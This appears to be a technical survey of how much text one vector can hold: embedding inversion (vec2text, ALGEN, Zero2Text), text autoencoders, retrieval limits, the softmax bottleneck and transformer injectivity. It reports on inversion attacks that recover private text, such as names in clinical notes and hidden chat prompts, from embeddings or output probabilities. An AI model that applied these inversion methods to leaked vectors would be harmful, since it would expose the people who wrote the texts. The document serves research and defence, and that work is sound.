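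The corrector did almost as well starting from random tokens as from the first network's guess, getting 50.0% and 51.6% of passages exactly right after 20 rounds. Re-embedding made a much larger difference. In another comparison, the corrector reached 52.0% after 50 rounds, while a version that revised its guesses without re-embedding them reached 4.2%. The 92% result therefore depends on checking each guess against the embedding model, which a decoder that reads a vector once cannot do.

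At 3 to 4 bits per token, a 32-token passage contains roughly 100 to 130 bits, less than a fifth of a bit for each of the embedding's 768 numbers. Even so, recovery fell quickly as passages got longer. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, whose vectors have 1,536 numbers, vec2text exactly reproduced 60.9% of web passages of about 32 tokens, but only 8.0% of those of about 81 tokens. On datasets it had not trained on, its BLEU score fell from 95.5 for questions of about 16 tokens to between 14 and 26 for texts of about 125 to 128 tokens.

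An attack can recover much of a text even when it doesn't reproduce it exactly. On clinical notes cut to 32 tokens, Morris and colleagues' attack reproduced 26% of the notes exactly but recovered 89% of the full names. They expect better systems to recover longer texts, so the decline in recovery with length is at least partly due to their search.

### Embedding inversion in 2025 and 2026

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, retrained vec2text for two newer commercial models. They tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, or very roughly 13 to 18 tokens. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small (1,536 numbers), it reproduced 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones, ignoring capital letters. With Mistral's mistral-embed (1,024 numbers), it reproduced 18.5% and 31.6%, and with GTR-base, 11.1% and 14.8%.

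These rates are far below 92%, even though the texts were shorter. But the attack made at most five corrections, followed only one candidate at a time, and was trained on web passages rather than instructions, so the lower rates don't show that embeddings have become harder to invert. Recovery increased with vector width across the three models, but this doesn't show that width was the cause, because the models differ in much more than width and Elaasar and Lopes trained only one attack on each.

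Other researchers have reduced the preparation an attack needs. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two such methods. In ALGEN, from 2025, the attacker uses public data to train a generator that turns their own model's embeddings back into text, then uses a few leaked vectors to fit a linear map from the victim's embeddings to their own. Zero2Text, from 2026, requires no training in advance. A ready-made language model proposes sentences, and the attack scores them with a linear map between the two embedding spaces, which it learns as it goes. The attacker still needs query access to the victim's embedding model.

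### Autoencoders that use a single vector

Unlike the embedding models above, an autoencoder is trained to make its input text recoverable. In *SONAR*, Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023) built one for 200 languages from a translation model with 24 encoder and 24 decoder layers. They averaged the encoder's outputs into one vector of 1,024 numbers, and the decoder can attend only to that vector.

They trained several versions with different objectives, and what a vector retained depended on the objective. The table gives BLEU for reproducing a sentence in its own language, averaged over the 200 languages. The last column gives the error rate on a test of meaning, where a sentence's vector must be closer to that of its English translation than to those of similar sentences with changed names, numbers or causal relations.

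| Training objective | Reconstruction (BLEU) | Errors in matching translations |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 28.6 | 19.6% |
| Translation and exact copying | 94.6 | 65.7% |
| Released SONAR | 32.4 | 15.2% |
| Released SONAR with a further-trained decoder | 41.7 | 15.2% |

All four versions encode each sentence as a single vector, but only the one trained to copy comes close to preserving the wording. Its vectors are much worse for matching translations, so Duquenne and colleagues gave reconstruction very little weight in the released model. Further training of the decoder then added 9.3 points without changing the vectors, so the original decoder had evidently missed some of the wording they contained.

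The released model tends to keep the meaning and change a few words. In one long sentence about a professor in Halifax, it kept the names and institutions but changed "cautioned" to "warned" and "early days" to "early stages". The translation-only version, which used a single vector, scored only 2 BLEU points lower on translation into English than the original model, which attended to every word. The single-vector bottleneck had nearly disappeared for sentences of ordinary length.

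SONAR accepts up to 512 tokens, but its decoder doesn't accurately reproduce texts that long from their vectors. *ReconSpan* (Li, 2026) tested it on 500 windows of Wikipedia text at each of several lengths. SONAR reproduced 14.6% of 8-token windows exactly, 0.8% of 32-token windows, and none of 64 tokens or more. BLEU was 67 at 32 tokens, 45 at 64 and 6 at 256. Some of the errors on short windows may be harmless rewording, since SONAR was trained mainly to translate.

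Li's own autoencoder, ReconSpan, also encodes text in 1,024 numbers. It was trained only to reconstruct text, starting from the last token and working backwards. It exactly reproduced 70% of 8-token windows, 45% of 16-token windows and 2% of 32-token windows. On longer windows, it typically reproduced the last 7 to 10 tokens correctly before making its first error.

Bottleneck T5, which the programmer Linus Lee released in 2023, converts up to 512 tokens into 1,024 numbers and back. Willison (2023), in *Bottleneck T5 Text Autoencoder*, writes that it returns the original or "a close imitation". *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders* compares it with SONAR on one short paragraph about the models themselves. SONAR changed only a few words, whereas Bottleneck T5's output included made-up models called "TomatoBox" and "Text4Loaded". One paragraph is weak evidence, but it shows that a model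 that accepts 512 tokens may not accurately reproduce even a short text.

Reproducing long texts almost exactly still takes many vectors. In *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders*, Pathak, Jain and Berg (2026) encoded texts of up to 1,024 tokens as 256 vectors from a middle layer of an adapted language model. Their system, LLMAE, reproduced 97.4% of news articles word for word. At the maximum length, each vector of 896 numbers represents only four tokens.

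### Packing and robustness

Some researchers want language models to generate vectors instead of tokens. In *SONAR-LLM*, Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025) trained models that predict SONAR embeddings, which a frozen decoder turns into words. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), a successor to SONAR, includes a decoder trained further with such uses in mind. Predicted vectors are never exact, so the decoder has to produce the right text despite small errors.

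In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (CALM), Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) convert each chunk of four tokens into one vector. An autoencoder trained only for reconstruction recovered over 99.9% of tokens from vectors of 10 numbers. That is 0.4 tokens per number, about the same density as 1,568 tokens in an optimised vector of 4,096 numbers. A single-pass encoder can therefore pack text densely, at least in four-token chunks.

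But the code was too brittle to use. A small change to a vector could make the decoder produce completely unrelated tokens, and Shao and colleagues found it practically impossible to train a good language model on such vectors. They therefore made the encoder output a mean μ and a spread σ for each number, and gave the decoder a random sample:

z = μ + σ·ε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise. Because the decoder never gets exactly the same vector twice, it has to learn to map a whole neighbourhood of vectors to the same four tokens. The encoder could evade the noise by making σ tiny or μ huge, so the loss includes a penalty for straying from a standard normal distribution:

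loss = reconstruction loss + 0.001 × penalty

At first, this made things worse, because 71 of the 128 numbers in each vector turned into pure noise. Shao and colleagues fixed this by setting a floor below which reducing a number's penalty had no benefit. They also dropped 15% of the vector's numbers at random during training, which forces the encoder to store information redundantly, and masked 15% of the input tokens.

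The final version uses 128 numbers for four tokens and still gets over 99.9% of them right when the noise has a σ of about 0.3. Shannon's formula suggests why 10 numbers would no longer be enough. If each number has a total variance of 1, this noise accounts for 0.09 of it, which leaves at most ½·log₂(1/0.09) ≈ 1.7 bits per number. Ten numbers could then carry about 17 bits, or one arbitrary token, while 128 could carry about 220 bits. The larger encoding tolerates more noise, but its density is nearly 13 times lower, at 0.03 tokens per number.

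In return, a small language model trained on the vectors improved from 3.99 to 4.70 on BrierLM, a measure of prediction quality that Shao and colleagues devised. But when they made the smoothing penalty 100 times as strong, reconstruction accuracy fell to about 99% and the language model got much worse.

Noise also weakens attacks on ordinary embeddings. When Morris and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number of a GTR-base vector, search quality fell by 2%, but vec2text's BLEU score fell to 13% of its original value. If the vectors have length 1, then by Shannon's formula each can still carry over 1,400 bits at this noise level, more than ten times what a 32-token passage needs. The drop in BLEU may therefore come more from the corrector, which never trained on noisy vectors, than from lost information. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training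 with noise might help the attack.

Shao and colleagues call SONAR's autoencoder fragile, too. However, in an informal test reported in a comment by the *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders* author, its output began to break down only when the noise was about half as long as the vector, though this varied between texts. *The Semantic Bottleneck* (2026), which aims to turn brain recordings into text, treats reconstruction from exact vectors and reconstruction from imperfect predictions of them as separate requirements for an embedding.

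### Which comparisons are fair

The table shows the main results by the number of tokens per vector. The training figures for SONAR and the attack on ada-002 are estimates from *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders*.

| System | Numbers per vector | Tokens per vector | Reconstruction | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | 128 | 4 | Over 99.9% of tokens | 15 billion tokens |
| LLMAE | 896 | up to 4 | 97% of documents exact | 1.4 million documents |
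| ReconSpan | 1,024 | 8 | 70% exact, BLEU 88 | 10 billion tokens |
| ReconSpan | 1,024 | 32 | 2% exact, BLEU 56 | 10 billion tokens |
| SONAR | 1,024 | 8 | 15% exact, BLEU 70 | about 100 billion tokens |
| SONAR | 1,024 | 32 | 1% exact, BLEU 67 | about 100 billion tokens |
| Vec2text, GTR-base | 768 | 32 | 92% exact | 5 million passages |
| Vec2text, ada-002 | 1,536 | about 32 | 61% exact | about 350 million tokens |
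| Vec2text, ada-002 | 1,536 | about 81 | 8% exact | about 350 million tokens |
| Bottleneck T5 | 1,024 | up to 512 | No score reported | part of Wikipedia, amount unknown |

The fairest comparison is between SONAR and ReconSpan, because Li tested both on the same texts and their vectors have the same width. At 32 tokens, ReconSpan reproduced more texts exactly, but SONAR had the higher BLEU score. SONAR also has to handle 200 languages. The two ada-002 results are a reasonable guide to how length affects recovery, because they use the same embedding model and source of text.

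Vec2text's 92% isn't directly comparable to the autoencoders' scores. Vec2text queries the embedding model repeatedly, while the autoencoders decode a vector once, and it was tested on Wikipedia passages that resembled its training data. Token accuracy and exact matches are also very different measures. A decoder that gets each token right 99% of the time, independently, will reproduce only about 72% of 32-token passages without an error.

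### Text that only the right decoder can extract

Li also tested whether another language model could use ReconSpan's vectors directly. He trained an adapter and a small set of added weights so that Llama-3-8B could take a sequence of these vectors as input in place of text, with each vector representing about 8 to 10 tokens on average. On a test of news topics, the model scored 74.3% with the vectors, compared with 72.6% for the unmodified model with the text. On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage, it scored 10.0% with the vectors, compared with 75.8% with the text and 5.5% with vectors from the wrong passage.

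The LAMBADA score was 72.5% when ReconSpan's decoder first turned the vectors back into text, so most of the necessary wording had survived compression. The comparison is imperfect because the decoder received vectors computed from each chunk alone, while the vectors given to Llama also reflected all the text before the chunk.

Shao and colleagues found a similar gap with CALM. Their language model scored 4.70 on BrierLM when its input was the tokens decoded from each earlier vector, but 3.25 when its input was the vectors themselves. Decoding adds no information about the text, so the vectors already contained all the information in the tokens, but in a form that was harder for the model to use.

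## What can dot products and linear readouts not extract from one vector?

The simplest way to read something from a vector is to take its dot product with another vector, multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. Many search engines rank documents this way, and language models use dot products to score candidates for the next token. A linear probe, the simplest kind of probing classifier, is also a dot product, often with a constant added. These methods can all miss information that a more complex decoder would recover from the same vector.

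### Adding token vectors together

Suppose each token i in the vocabulary has its own random vector aᵢ, with d numbers and length 1. An encoder represents a text of k different tokens by adding up their vectors:

y = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ

To test whether token i is in the text, a decoder takes the dot product of aᵢ and y. For a token that is present, the result is

⟨aᵢ, y⟩ = 1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩

The 1 comes from the token itself, and the rest is interference from the other tokens. An absent token's dot product contains only interference. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each term in the sum is small, typically about 1/√d. The terms also differ in sign and partly cancel, so the total grows only as √(k/d).

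The decoder can count a token as present if the token's result is above 1/2. The table estimates how well this works with 4,096 dimensions and the 128,256 tokens of Llama 3's vocabulary, treating the interference as Gaussian.

| Tokens in the sum | Typical interference | Absent tokens wrongly counted as present |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.06 | practically none |
| 37 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 4 |
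| 256 | 0.25 | 2,900 |

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves a slightly more cautious version. If the tokens are chosen independently of the random vectors and there is no other noise, every dot product is within ε of its correct value with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2|V|/δ)

With ε = 1/2 and δ = 1%, 4,096 dimensions are enough for 30 tokens.

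This guarantee covers a typical text but not every text. Among the 8 billion pairs of tokens, a few will have dot products of about 0.1 by chance. Five of those with the same sign would add up to 1/2, enough to make an absent token look present. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the number of dimensions a linear decoder needs to work for every set of k tokens grows almost as k². This is true even if the decoder uses different vectors from the ones the encoder added up.

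### What sparse recovery adds

Interference acts as noise in a dot product, but the correct list of tokens would account for all of it. Sparse recovery uses this fact by looking for a weight for every token such that the weighted vectors add up to y. Because there are far more tokens than dimensions, infinitely many sets of weights work. The standard method picks the set with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to make most weights zero. According to a classical result that Garg and colleagues cite, this recovers every set of k tokens from a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(|V|/k).

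*Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors* (Summers-Stay, Sutor and Li, 2018) compared methods for recovering words from the sum of their vectors, using trained word vectors of 300 numbers and a dictionary of 100,000 words. Looking for the words nearest to the sum recovered 2 words, about what the calculation for random vectors would suggest. A basic form of sparse recovery found 5. The best method found 36 by repeating the sparse search with many settings, keeping the 300 strongest candidates, and then solving for their weights exactly.

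They also give theoretical limits on how many words can be recovered in most cases with a dictionary of 10,000 words: 11 from 100 dimensions, 41 from 300 and 97 from 600. All three fit d ≈ 1.33·k·ln(|V|/k), where d is the number of dimensions, k the number of words recovered and |V| the dictionary size. If the same constant held for Llama 3's vocabulary, 4,096 dimensions would be enough for about 570 tokens, compared with about 50 for dot products at a similar success rate.

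Khodak (2018), in *On the Compressed Sensing Properties of Word Embeddings*, found that trained word vectors are more efficient than random ones for recovering the words of a text from the sum of their vectors. Summers-Stay and colleagues recovered over 90 words when the words were related in meaning, but only about 20 when they were unrelated.

Neither method can recover word order from a plain sum. "The harbour froze in March" and "In March the harbour froze" give the same vector if capital letters don't matter, so no decoder could tell them apart. The encoder has to mark each token's position before adding. *Resonator networks for factoring distributed representations of data structures* (2020) describes one such code:

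s = x₀ + ρ(x₁) + ρ²(x₂)

Here ρ shifts every number in a vector one place along and moves the last number to the front. To test whether the third token is "froze", the decoder applies ρ twice to the vector for "froze" and takes the dot product of the result with s. The decoder now has to distinguish k × |V| combinations of token and position, but Vompa's formula contains only the logarithm of that number. If shifted vectors behave like fresh random ones, the guaranteed length therefore falls only from 30 tokens to 25.

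### Which sets of documents can a query retrieve?

A search engine only has to score relevant documents higher than irrelevant ones, not recover their words. *Sparse, Dense, and Attentional Representations for Text Retrieval* (2020) notes that recovering a text's words from a compressed vector is strictly harder than recovering dot products. But ranking by dot products also has limits, which Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) studied in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*.

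They start from a relevance matrix, with a row for each query, a column for each document, and a 1 wherever the document is relevant to the query. For three documents and every possible pair of relevant ones, the matrix is:

| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Query B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Query C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A single-vector system gives each query and each document one vector of d numbers and scores each query-document pair by dot product. The matrix of all scores then has rank at most d, which limits the patterns of relevance the system can reproduce.

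The first version of the paper measured this limit by sign rank, the smallest rank of any matrix that is positive where the relevance matrix has a 1 and negative where it has a 0. The number of dimensions needed is either the sign rank or one less. The proof was correct, but the bound is weak because sign rank is at most 2k when no query has more than k relevant documents, however large the collection is. Weller and colleagues explain in their revision that earlier mathematicians had already shown this.

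A construction with polynomials shows how so few dimensions can be enough. Number the documents t = 1, 2, 3, … and give document t the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). For a query whose relevant documents are a and b, take the polynomial

−(t − a)²(t − b)²

and use its coefficients, apart from the constant term, as the query vector. The dot product then equals the polynomial plus a constant that is the same for all documents. It is highest at a and b and lower everywhere else, so four dimensions can return any pair from a collection of any size.

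In practice, rounding would ruin this scheme. With a million documents, a relevant document's score can exceed its neighbour's by only 1, while the terms that make up each score exceed 10²⁴. The revised theorem therefore requires a margin. For vectors of length 1, every relevant document must score at least 2γ higher than every irrelevant one. If a system can return every set of k documents out of n with this margin, then

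(number of sets of k documents) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

The proof is a packing argument. Query vectors for different sets must be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them don't overlap. All these balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, and comparing volumes gives the bound. With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, being able to return any pair takes at least 12 dimensions, and being able to return any set of 100 takes at least 425.

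### Free embeddings and the LIMIT dataset

Weller and colleagues next optimised the query and document vectors directly by gradient descent, without text or an embedding model. They required the vectors to retrieve every pair of documents, and added documents until the optimisation failed. It failed at 14 documents in 5 dimensions, 36 in 10, 120 in 20 and 626 in 45. A cubic curve fitted to these results predicts failure at about 4 million documents in 1,024 dimensions and 250 million in 4,096.

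Weller and colleagues call this the best case for any embedding model, but a failed search doesn't prove that no solution exists. With exact arithmetic, 5 dimensions are enough for any number of documents even if all vectors have length 1, yet the search failed at 14. They mention concurrent work that solved such tasks in fewer dimensions with a different loss and no margin. The predictions for large models also extrapolate the curve to about 90 times the largest width tested.

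They then built LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short descriptions of people and what they like. Its 1,000 queries have the form "Who likes X?", and each has exactly two correct answers. All the answers come from the same 46 people, and the queries cover nearly all 1,035 possible pairs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that appear among the top 100 results in the full dataset, and among the top 2 in a small version with only those 46 people.

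| System | Full dataset, top 100 | 46 people, top 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Promptriever, one vector of 4,096 numbers | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| Gemini Embeddings, one vector of 3,072 numbers | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3 Embedding, one vector of 4,096 numbers | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, one vector per token | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25, word matching | 93.6 | 97.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 descriptions and all 1,000 queries as text, answered every query correctly.

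These scores are poor evidence for the theorem. Free embeddings solved the small version in 12 dimensions, so a lack of dimensions can't explain why models with thousands of them fail. Weller and colleagues accept that the failure suggests other weaknesses. They blame the task itself rather than unfamiliar data, because training on similar examples barely helped, and the share of correct answers in the top 10 never rose above 2.8%. But a later study, *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, found that task-specific training closed much of the gap between single-vector and multi-vector models, according to *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026). The later study also found that dimension alone doesn't fully explain the LIMIT results.

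### An exponential gap between one vector and many

Multi-vector systems such as GTE-ModernColBERT keep a vector for every token. For each query vector, they take the highest dot product with any document vector, then average these values. Agarwal and colleagues prove that for some tasks this approach is exponentially more compact than using one vector.

In the task, a query lists m requirements, each with 4m² acceptable alternatives, and a document is relevant if it meets every requirement in at least one way. For example, a shopper might want a coat that is black or navy, and also wool or cotton. The multi-vector system gives each requirement its own query vector and each document property its own document vector. The best match score for a requirement is a fixed positive number if the document meets it and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores reaches its maximum only if the document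 meets every requirement.

Agarwal and colleagues use a known lower bound on sign rank to show that the dimension of a single vector must grow exponentially with m, while the total size of the multi-vector representation grows only as m⁶. Their lower bound requires no margin, unlike the revised theorem of Weller and colleagues. The 2k limit does not rule out this result because k, the number of relevant documents per query, is enormous here.

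The result requires a collection that contains every possible document with N yes-or-no properties, where N = 17⁶ × 4m³, and a ranking that is exactly right for every query. Even for m = 2, N is about 772 million, and the multi-vector construction uses that many vectors for each document. The proof gives a growth rate but no usable number of dimensions for a realistic collection. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the gap remains if the system is allowed to make a few mistakes.

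Earlier in 2026, Jayaram proved an exponential gap for a different goal, approximating the multi-vector scores. Agarwal and colleagues show that a single vector of moderate size can still rank the documents correctly in Jayaram's example, so a vector can preserve a ranking without preserving the scores.

They also built ANDOR, a dataset of 50,000 products with shopping queries of this kind. Jina Embeddings v4 can produce either one vector or one per token, and they trained both kinds of output together on the task. The multi-vector output then found about twice as many of the correct products in its top 2 results as the single vector did. But each test query has only two correct products, so five dimensions could in principle rank both first for every query. The multi-vector output also uses at least about 5,000 numbers for a typical product, compared with 2,048 for the single vector. So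 the experiment is better evidence about what models learn in practice than about what one vector can represent.

### The softmax bottleneck

A language model's next-token scores are dot products between the final hidden state h, which many models first rescale, and a vector wᵢ for each vocabulary entry. The log-probabilities are therefore

log pᵢ = ⟨wᵢ, h⟩ − log Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Llama-3.1-8B computes 128,256 probabilities from the 4,096 numbers in h, so it cannot produce every possible combination of probabilities. Researchers call this restriction the softmax bottleneck.

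For example, suppose h has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the vectors for four tokens are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Subtracting the last token's log-probability from the others cancels log Z and leaves

log(p₁/p₄) = h₁, log(p₂/p₄) = h₂, log(p₃/p₄) = h₁ + h₂

Any hidden state that makes the first two tokens each twice as likely as the fourth must also make the third four times as likely as the fourth.

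Solving the same equations also recovers the state. In the example, the first two ratios determine h₁ and h₂. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) shows that the log-probabilities of d + 1 suitable tokens determine a state of width d. Its method uses about 100 more in practice, because some tokens have nearly redundant vectors. Someone who doesn't know the vectors wᵢ can still recover the state up to an unknown linear transformation.

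The bottleneck therefore limits the model's predictions but doesn't hide what is in the final state. In exact arithmetic, any trace of the earlier text in that state must affect the probabilities, even if only those of very unlikely tokens. Recovering the text is harder than recovering the state. Nazir and colleagues trained a nonlinear decoder to do it, which reproduced 24.3% of Llama 2 Chat's hidden prompts exactly from the probabilities at a single step.

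### Linear probes and stored passages

A linear probe works like the dot-product test for a token, except that researchers learn the probe's vector from examples. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing, because extracting it may take sparse recovery or another nonlinear method. The same is true of the classifiers that Conneau and colleagues trained on sentence vectors. Garg and colleagues prove that adding a constant and a nonlinear activation to the probe only slightly raises the number of properties it can distinguish.

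Anything else a hidden state contains acts as noise in this test, and Vompa points out that interference and other noise count toward the same limit. In the example with 4,096 dimensions, noise that typically shifts each dot product by 0.08 would cut the number of reliably identifiable tokens from 37 to about 11.

Even very accurate probes may not be enough to reconstruct a passage. Suppose a researcher trains one probe to detect each of Llama 3's 128,256 tokens, and each probe is right 99% of the time. Running them all on "The harbour froze in March" would produce about 1,280 false positives along with the five real tokens. Recovering the order would take further probes for each position.

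A probe for a word can also succeed without detecting the word itself. Vompa notes that concepts often found together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. This similarity helps with ordinary text but not with "Christmas in July". A probe for "March" might likewise respond to spring weather. To show that a state encodes the wording, researchers need to test probes on texts with unexpected words.

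A probe doesn't show how the model uses the information either. Garg and colleagues show that the best vector for detecting a property can differ from the one that represents it, because the probe also has to avoid responding to other properties. The model may have access to information that probes miss. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can perform a form of sparse recovery over several layers, though this doesn't establish that trained language models do so.

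## Does a hidden state determine the text that came before it?

If a probe fails to recover information from a hidden state, the information may still be there. Nikolaou and colleagues address this possibility with a theorem, which implies that two different texts almost never produce exactly the same final-layer state at the last token.

### The injectivity theorem

Let r(s; θ) be the last-token state that a model with weights θ produces for the text s. For any two texts that fit into the context window, the theorem states that

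s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

with probability one. The probability comes from the initial weights, which must be drawn at random from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian. Training may then take any finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. The model must use causal attention, and its components must be real-analytic, which roughly means perfectly smooth. The common activation function GELU qualifies, but ReLU doesn't because it has a kink at zero.

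The proof looks at the squared distance between two texts' states as a function of the weights:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. For a model with two weights, such a set could be a curve in the plane. The curve has no area, so a randomly chosen point has probability zero of landing on it.

h is not zero everywhere if at least one setting of the weights gives the two texts different last states. If the texts end in different tokens, switching off the layers makes each last state the last token's embedding plus its position embedding. "The harbour froze in March" and "The river froze in March" end in the same token, but one attention head can make the last position attend almost entirely to the second word and copy it. A context window allows only finitely many pairs of texts, so the set of weights that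 cause any collision also has measure zero.

Randomly initialized weights still have probability zero of causing a collision after training. A gradient step can stretch and bend the space of weights but, apart from negligible exceptions, can't flatten a region with volume into a set with zero volume.

Collisions are still possible if someone sets the weights by hand, for example by giving two vocabulary entries the same embedding. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to the states after every layer, but notes that the proof does not cover the clipped gradients and low-precision updates used in real training. The theorem is therefore a strong reason to expect no collisions in an actual trained model, but it does not guarantee this.

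### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues compared the hidden states of 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, other web pages and computer code, about 5 billion pairs in all. They counted two states as colliding if they were less than 10⁻⁶ apart, and found no collisions in any model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 after the last layer. Much of this growth probably comes from the vectors getting longer, since von Strauss found that separation stayed roughly stable across layers after correcting for length.

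In a second test, they took the ten texts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each. This gave about 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3-1B, again without a collision. But the texts in each pair differ only in their last token, which affects the last state most directly. A better test of whether the state determines the earlier text would use pairs that differ in a single early word.

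Rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits caused no collisions either. Rounding the activations, which include the states themselves, can cause collisions. In Llama 3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found none at 8 bits but a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

### Unlimited precision and 16-bit numbers

We can infer little about capacity from injectivity because the theorem applies to states made of real numbers with unlimited digits. A single such number can encode a text of any length. For example, we could give each token in the vocabulary a six-digit code and write the codes for the text one after another behind a decimal point.

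Stored vectors are subject to the counting bound. For Llama-3.1-8B, the table compares the number of possible texts with the 2^65,536 possible vectors.

| Tokens in the text | Possible texts | Texts and vectors compared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2^1,697 | 2^63,839 vectors for each text |
| 3,862 | 2^65,533 | about 8 vectors for each text |
| 10,000 | 2^169,687 | 2^104,151 texts for each vector |
| 100,000 | 2^1,696,867 | 2^1,631,331 texts for each vector |

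At 100 tokens, every possible text can have its own vector, but at 10,000 tokens, some texts must share a vector whatever the model's weights are. Nearly all possible texts of that length are gibberish, and there could in principle still be enough vectors for all the ordinary prose. At 100,000 tokens, there are far more prose texts than vectors, so many readable texts must share one. The theorem still holds at these lengths because it applies to the states before they are rounded for storage.

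Although there are enough vectors for short texts, the model may not use them evenly. If the distance of 0.001 after Llama's first layer were spread equally over all 4,096 numbers, each number would differ by only about 0.000016. Neighbouring bfloat16 values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding could erase the difference if the state's numbers were about that size.

### Texts whose last states converge

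The states of some texts are much closer together than this. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) compares a text of n tokens with the same text plus one more copy of its last token. It proves that the two last-token states become arbitrarily close as n grows, if the token vectors are bounded and the influence of position fades with distance.

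Both texts end in the same token, so their last positions start from the same embedding and only attention can make them different. Attention weights add to 1, so an extra token in a long text changes the weighted average very little. The next layer then receives nearly identical inputs, and the same argument applies.

For example, suppose an attention head averages equally over a 0 followed by a run of 1s. The average is 0.9 with nine 1s and about 0.909 with ten. With ninety-nine and a hundred 1s, it is 0.99 and about 0.9901. Between 1/2 and 1, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/256, so the first two averages round to 230/256 and 233/256, but the other two both round to 253/256.

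In Gemma 7B, the difference between the hidden states for sequences of n and n + 1 ones was close to the limit of machine precision at around 50 digits. The difference shrank more slowly when the earlier digits were random. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart in a copying task.

If two texts have the same stored last state, the model gives them the same next-token probabilities. If the task is to count the ones in each text and the counts differ, at least one answer must be wrong. Barbero and colleagues found that the errors of Gemini 1.5, a larger Google model, grew rapidly as sequences got longer. Its most common answer was 100, which suggests that it was estimating rather than counting.

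Gemini 1.5 also had trouble copying a single digit. When asked for the last digit of a long run of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" once the sequence reached about 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first. The convergence theorem doesn't cover this task, because a text ending in 0 and one ending in 1 have different last tokens. Barbero and colleagues explain the failure with a second result, which bounds how much the final state can change when one input token changes. The bound adds up the routes by which attention can carry information from that token to the final state, and early tokens have many more of these routes than the last token, which has only one.

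These failures fit the theory but are weak evidence for it, because Barbero and colleagues measured states in Gemma, not Gemini, and a model can count badly even when its states differ. They also acknowledge that rotary encodings, which many current models use to represent position, may not meet the theorem's condition that positional influence fades. In their tests of a single untrained layer, the states still converged with all four treatments of position.

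### Why both results can be true

The two theorems are compatible. The distance between the two states is above zero at any fixed length, as injectivity requires, but it approaches zero as the length grows, as 1/n does. Once the distance is small enough, rounding makes the two states identical.

Injectivity also depends on the architecture. Barbero and colleagues show that a transformer without causal attention or positional information produces the same hidden state for "10" and "1100" whatever its weights, because its attention averages depend only on the proportions of the two digits. The injectivity proof has to rule out this case for ordinary models.

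It's less clear how often the hidden states of ordinary texts come close together. In GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between last states rose with text length at first and then levelled off. Von Strauss found that the worst-separated pairs got closer in longer contexts, but his measure divides the distance by the number of positions at which the texts differ. Longer texts can differ in more positions, so this measure could fall even if the distances stayed the same.

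Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe or inversion method fails, missing information isn't the reason. This is correct for exact states but not for all stored states, and long runs of ones are a counterexample. The conclusion may well hold in practice for short, ordinary texts, but it doesn't explain how to recover the text.

### Recovering one token from each state

To recover texts, Nikolaou and colleagues developed an algorithm called SipIt. It does not work from the last state alone. It needs the hidden state at every position after some layer and recovers one token from each:

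1. At the first position, the algorithm tries a token, runs the model, and compares the result with the given state. It tries other tokens until one matches.
2. At the second position, it puts the recovered first token in front of each candidate and again looks for a match.
3. It continues in this way to the end of the text.

For "The harbour froze in March", SipIt recovers "The" from the first state, then uses the second state and "The" to recover "harbour". Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so five positions require at most 5 × 128,256 = 641,280 trials. SipIt usually needs far fewer because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first.

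In GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered all 100 test texts of 20 tokens exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took about 65 minutes per text. In a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, SipIt recovered every token of the 10-token test texts, trying an average of 0.21% of the vocabulary, or about 270 tokens.

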